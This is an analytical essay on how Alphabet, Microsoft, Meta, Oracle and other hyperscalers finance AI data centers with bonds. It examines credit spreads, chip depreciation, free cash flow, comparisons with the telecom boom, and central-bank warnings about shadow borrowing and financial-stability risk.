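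The gap of 37 basis points costs a company $92.5 million a year on $25 billion of bonds. That is less than 0.05% of the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet planned to invest in 2026, which supports Queen's doubt that spreads would slow the borrowing. The same widening hurts an investor more, because it cuts the price of a bond with a duration of 12 by about 4.4%, or $44 million on a $1 billion holding.

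The comparison is rough because the 115 figure comes from Goldman and the 78 from ICE BofA, and the two averages cover different mixes of bonds. Papai's index figures allow a better check. Removing the nine AI companies, which made up about 6% of the index, lowered its average spread by 2 to 2.5 basis points. This implies that the average spread on their bonds was roughly 33 to 42 basis points higher than on the rest.

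A year earlier, removing the same nine companies had raised the average spread by half a basis point, so they had been paying less than other borrowers. Oracle, one of the nine, probably explains some of the change. Maturity does not explain it. Longer bonds usually pay wider spreads, but these companies' bonds were already longer than average a year earlier.

Higher Treasury yields have raised borrowing costs by even more. Microsoft's new 30-year bond paid a 6.25% coupon at a spread of 95 basis points, which implies a Treasury yield of about 5.3%. The comparable Treasury yield was 4.66% when Meta sold its bonds in October 2025.

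### Too many bonds, or weaker borrowers

Portfolio managers told Reuters they worried more about the volume of borrowing and surprise bond sales than about default. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said investors could plan for large borrowing programs if companies gave clear guidance, but lost confidence when a company unexpectedly borrowed again within months.

The timing of price moves supports the view that spreads widened mainly because of the supply of new bonds. According to Papai, spreads on AI debt widened at the start of each burst of sales and narrowed in quiet months such as May and September. If investors were mainly reassessing the companies' ability to repay, spreads should not have narrowed so much in a month without new bonds.

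Microsoft is an even better test. *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported that it has the highest possible rating and, unlike the other hyperscalers, still expected positive free cash flow. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reported that investors ordered more than four times the bonds on offer. The spread on an older Microsoft bond due in 2057 had widened by about 15 basis points during October, to 74, and the new 30-year bond had a spread of 95. The difference of 21 basis points roughly measures the concession, the extra yield Microsoft offered to sell the new bond, but it isn't exact because the older bond has a lower coupon. Hardly anyone thinks Microsoft is likely to default, so most of the concession must be the price of selling $25 billion of bonds at once.

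Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. In September 2026 he pointed out that credit default swaps on the hyperscalers had become more expensive, while those on banks, the largest group of bond issuers, had not. He concluded that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals." His argument is serious because investors can trade swaps without buying the new bonds, so a glut of bonds should affect swap prices less directly.

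But lenders also buy swaps to protect themselves, and they need more protection when they lend more. Papai said that clients who had last traded swaps before the 2008 financial crisis were asking for prices again. It is also hard to infer the chance of default from swap prices. Under the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money, Meta's 116 basis points would imply about a 9% chance of default within five years. Historically, well under 1% of companies with ratings like Meta's have defaulted over that period. Most of the price must therefore reflect other factors, including the difficulty of finding anyone to sell the protection.

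Supply explains most of the widening in the four stronger companies' spreads, while Oracle's spreads reflect real doubts about its credit. Credit doubts also played some part for the stronger companies. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that he was selective partly because he could not see what return the investment would earn, which is a mild doubt about credit.

Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AA-rated borrowers were paying spreads closer to those of BBB-rated companies. In early November 2026, concessions on AI deals averaged about 18 basis points, compared with less than 7 for other borrowers. If large investors are close to their limits, additional supply may require bigger concessions even if nobody's opinion of the company has changed.

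Selling bonds in other currencies is one way around those limits. Alphabet's €6 billion sale drew more than €17 billion of orders (Kitson, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, 2026). Its Hong Kong and Singapore bonds drew about $5 billion in early orders, though these included orders from the banks arranging the deals (AsiaOne, *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b*, 2026). Papai expected the dollar share of hyperscaler borrowing to fall from about 80% in 2026 to 70% in 2027.

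Other companies had largely avoided the higher borrowing costs by the end of November. Early that month, Goldman had warned that the average investment-grade spread could pass its March high of 93 basis points within weeks. On November 30, Brill put the average spread in the high 70s, about where it had been when Alphabet sold its bonds a year earlier.

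## Whether the borrowing is evidence of an AI bubble

People who call AI a bubble may mean that investors are paying too much for AI shares, that companies are building too many data centers, or that debt could spread losses through the financial system. These claims need different evidence, because the hyperscalers could waste much of the money they borrowed and still repay every bond.

Shares are overpriced if they cost more than the companies' future cash flows are worth, which could be true even if every data center is full. Overbuilding would show up as idle computers and falling rents for computing power. Whether losses spread depends on who holds the debt, how much they have borrowed themselves, and whether a loss would force them to sell other assets.

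Borrowing is weak evidence that shares are overpriced, since a company can borrow for a good investment as easily as for a bad one. It matters more to whether companies are overbuilding, because it lets them build faster than their income alone would allow. It matters most to the risk to the financial system, because lenders would share any losses.

### Share prices

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested the prices of 12 AI-related shares. They estimated a coefficient for how strongly each day's price depends on the previous day's. A coefficient of 1 means the price moves randomly from its last value, while one above 1 means rises lead to further rises, as they would in a bubble. They dated the start of a bubble to when their test statistic rose above a threshold, provided it stayed there for at least two months.

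AI shares are much more volatile in some periods than in others. An older test that does not account for this found bubbles in the shares of nearly all the companies, while the new test, which does, found far fewer. Alphabet, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker Micron entered bubbles in September or October 2025 that had not ended by the time the data stopped in 2026. The new test found no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, or in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. It did detect the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq, from April 1995 to September 2000.

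This is useful evidence against a market-wide bubble, but weaker evidence that Alphabet was overpriced. Prices can grow explosively because profits do. Nvidia's bubble supposedly collapsed in September 2024, yet its shares reached $147 that November, about eight times their price in January 2023, and the company was worth about $4.5 trillion in March 2026. Alphabet's result is also less certain than Micron's. Of the 12, only Micron has a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient that lies entirely above 1.

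In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) propose combining five kinds of evidence: how exposed a company is to AI, what its future cash flows are worth, how its price has moved, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its capital expenditure can pay for itself. They did not run these tests. They conclude from existing research that AI has "localized bubble dynamics," with the most risk in private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. They see better support for the large public companies that supply AI infrastructure. Their reading of the research is sensible, but it cannot confirm Sarkar and Wells's results.

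### What a data center has to earn

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 5% interest and spends half on chips and half on buildings that last 25 years. Depreciation spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life, so the yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last.

| Yearly cost | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips | 1.0 | 1.7 |
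| Depreciation of buildings | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1.7** | **2.4** |

Customers have to pay this much, plus the cost of power, staff and repairs, before the company makes any profit.

The example probably understates the problem. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) cite a rule of thumb that equipment accounts for three quarters of spending on a new data center. With that split, the yearly cost is $2.1 billion if the equipment lasts five years and $3.1 billion if it lasts three.

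The dispute over chip lifetimes is mainly about how long a chip is worth running. A chip may work for many years, but newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so the rent an old one can earn falls. Skeptics expect new chips to make older ones obsolete sooner than the four to six years Moody's assumes, while optimists expect owners to move older chips to less demanding work and keep earning money from them. Rents for chips that are four or five years old would be the best evidence, but most of the chips bought in this boom are much younger.

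A company that assumes too long a life for its chips reports too much profit. If it assumes five years and they last three, it overstates its profit by about $0.7 billion a year and then has to write off the remaining $2 billion at the end of the third year. The assumption doesn't affect cash flow, but the company has to buy replacements two years earlier than it planned.

### Spending ahead of income

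Investors were already uneasy in late 2025. Reuters' *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025) reports that the bank UBS counted $125 billion of AI data center and project financing deals that year through November, up from $15 billion in the same period of 2024. Anton Dombrovskiy of the investment firm T. Rowe Price called AI credit "the area to watch" because much more borrowing was coming.

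Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management went further, and as of November 25 his team had bought none of the recently issued AI bonds. He wanted to see data centers open on time, on budget and with customers waiting, and until then thought lenders should be "compensated like an equity ... not debt." His argument is strong for a developer with one unfinished campus but much weaker for Amazon, which must repay its bondholders even if its data centers fail.

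Cash flow has worsened since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had capital expenditure of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Capital expenditure was 121% of the cash its operations generated (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Alphabet could still report a profit because profit deducts only that quarter's depreciation, while free cash flow deducts the full price of the equipment. Its shares fell 12.64% the next day (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026).

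The Next Web reported in October that construction had also pushed Meta's free cash flow below zero. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six of the largest hyperscalers, including SpaceX by its count, with no recovery until 2029. In October, Microsoft still expected positive free cash flow, so S&P may have been too pessimistic about Microsoft, or may measure cash flow differently.

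Any company that builds ahead of demand will spend more than it earns for a while, so negative free cash flow does not prove that companies are overbuilding. That depends on whether the revenue follows. Brill, the Invesco bond manager, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capital expenditure will grow more slowly from 2028. These forecasts describe what has to happen for the spending to pay off, but they are not evidence that it will.

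Brill's best argument is that income has grown along with debt. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) by $323 billion. The added debt is about 1.1 times the added yearly EBITDA, a comfortable ratio by most lenders' standards. Brill has an interest in the argument, since Invesco's portfolios may hold this debt, but the comparison is fair.

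Its weakness is that EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the cost most in dispute. Suppose the $10 billion data center above, with half its cost in chips, brings in $2.5 billion a year and costs $0.5 billion to run. Its EBITDA is $2 billion however long the chips last. If they last five years, it makes a profit of $0.3 billion a year before tax. If they last three, it loses about $0.4 billion a year, and a company that kept building data centers like it would report rising EBITDA while losing money.

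Cloud revenue is better evidence of demand. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, beating analysts' forecast of $28.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026), a Chinese news report. Annualized, the increase is about $62 billion.

As a rough estimate, each $100 billion of capital expenditure adds $21 billion a year in depreciation and financing costs, if equipment is three quarters of the total and lasts five years, and financing costs 5% a year. Alphabet's spending of roughly $92 billion in 2025 and $200 billion in 2026 would together add about $61 billion a year. The growth in its cloud revenue would just cover that, before power and staff. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Alphabet, because many of the data centers it paid for in 2026 have not opened and some of the equipment serves its search engine and its Gemini models. But Alphabet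 expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, so its cloud revenue has to keep growing very quickly.

Some of this demand also depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, listed AI labs among the customers behind its growth, and such companies often pay for computing with money raised from investors. If investors stopped funding them, the cloud companies would lose that revenue just as their new data centers opened.

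Oracle is the most exposed to a single customer. Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI helped its shares almost double by September 2025, but by December 11 they had fallen 42% from their peak, and its credit default swaps were the most expensive since 2009. A backlog of orders like Oracle's is weaker evidence than revenue because customers may not be able to pay for everything they have ordered.

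The evidence so far points more to strong demand than to widespread overbuilding. It is much less clear that meeting this demand will be profitable, and Alphabet's results are not enough to show whether it will be for Oracle or smaller developers.

### The telecom boom

The usual historical warning is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that took years longer to arrive than they expected. Two of the biggest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The cable eventually proved useful, as Wang and Chen point out, but too late for many of the people who financed it.

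Most hyperscalers are much stronger borrowers than the telecom builders were. Many telecom builders had little income apart from the networks they were expanding, while Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter that its free cash flow was negative. The hyperscalers also entered the boom with much less debt, relative to their assets, than other American companies. Oracle and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave are more like the telecom builders, because they depend on a few customers and have less other income.

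By one measure, the AI boom also looked smaller than the dot-com boom. Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on data centers and chip factories at about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, half the rise in technology investment during the earlier boom. But total technology investment had reached 5% of GDP, above its 2000 peak, and the hyperscalers have raised their spending sharply since mid-2025.

Overbuilding AI data centers is worse than overbuilding fiber networks in one respect. Unused fiber can sit in the ground for a decade until traffic catches up, but a chip left idle for three years may lose most of its value. A later owner could still use the buildings and power connections, but these may be only a quarter of the cost.

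### How losses could spread

Aldasoro and colleagues work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Writing in a personal capacity in January 2026, they judged the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate." Private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, but these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. They said a collapse in AI investment could still slow the economy. Past investment booms ended with GDP growth slowing by more than one percentage point on average, and the dot-com bust was the worst.

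The economists also thought that share prices reflected far more optimism about AI than debt pricing did. Private credit loans to AI companies carried a spread of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 points on other loans. Lenders therefore seemed to think AI companies were about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders expected exceptional profits. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

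The gap between loan pricing and share prices is a reason to look more closely at both markets, but it does not show that either is wrong. A lender earns the same interest however well a company does, so a company can have an average chance of default and still offer shareholders a very large possible gain. The loans also averaged $169 million, so most of the borrowers were probably far smaller than the companies whose share prices had risen most.

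In March, three other BIS economists examined vehicles like the one that financed Hyperion. Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) names them as Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov. In BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), they call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscalers' balance sheets. The lenders are often insurers and private credit funds, and banks give the vehicles credit lines.

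Suppose demand for AI computing collapses and a hyperscaler leaves a campus that it rents from such a vehicle. The vehicle loses its income and may struggle to refinance its loans. The hyperscaler has to pay on its guarantee when its business is already weak. If that payment falls short, insurers and funds take losses and may lend less to other borrowers. Hyperion is fairly safe from the refinancing problem, since its notes run until 2049, but a developer with a short construction loan would face it quickly.

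By November 2026 officials sounded more worried. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers' bonds would make up about 8% of investment-grade corporate bonds sold in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expected AI companies to need even more financing in 2027.

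The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, so it measures what the companies might have to pay rather than likely losses. Circular financing is harder to measure. One company may finance a data center, sell equipment to it and rent computing power from it, which makes it difficult to tell who would bear the loss if the project failed.

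Companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week that month, Morningstar reported, before recovering some of it. Hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited, and the Bank judged the UK financial system resilient. This is reassuring about a fall in share prices but much less informative about defaults, because a shareholder who has not borrowed can wait for prices to recover, while a vehicle that cannot repay its loan may have to sell its data center.

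The BIS economists and the Bank warn about what could happen if AI disappoints investors. Their warnings are good reasons to watch who holds the debt, but they do not show that investors have overpaid for AI shares or that companies have built too much.

### What a loss of credit would slow

In December 2025 the Bank of England said that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Large technology companies were likely to raise about half of their share of this from outside sources, mostly as debt, according to Newswav. Brill concludes that the pace of AI construction now depends partly on whether bond investors keep buying.

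In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated about $42 billion, or 82% of its capital expenditure. If it had lost all outside funding and stopped paying its shareholders, it would have had to cut that spending by about 18% or draw on its savings. Even with that cut, it could have spent about $170 billion a year, far more than in 2025. It was also raising money well ahead of need, with $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from notes that quarter, together more than four times its shortfall.

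Alphabet would depend more on borrowing in 2027. If its cash from operations grew by 30%, to about $220 billion a year, that cash would still fall at least $80 billion short of its planned spending. Alphabet could not simply cut its spending by that amount, because it has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A credit squeeze would therefore slow the growth of Alphabet's computing power considerably but be unlikely to stop it.

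Weaker borrowers would have to stop sooner. Brill reports that credit investors increasingly prefer completed projects to ones still under construction, and want faster repayment and stronger leases. Data center developers without a signed tenant would probably lose funding first, followed by specialist cloud companies and Oracle. That would also hurt AI companies such as OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power from companies that have to borrow to build it.

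The stronger hyperscalers would probably cut share buybacks first and then postpone new campuses, while still buying chips for buildings that are nearly ready. Computing power would keep growing for a year or two as those buildings filled, then slow when the postponed campuses were due to open.
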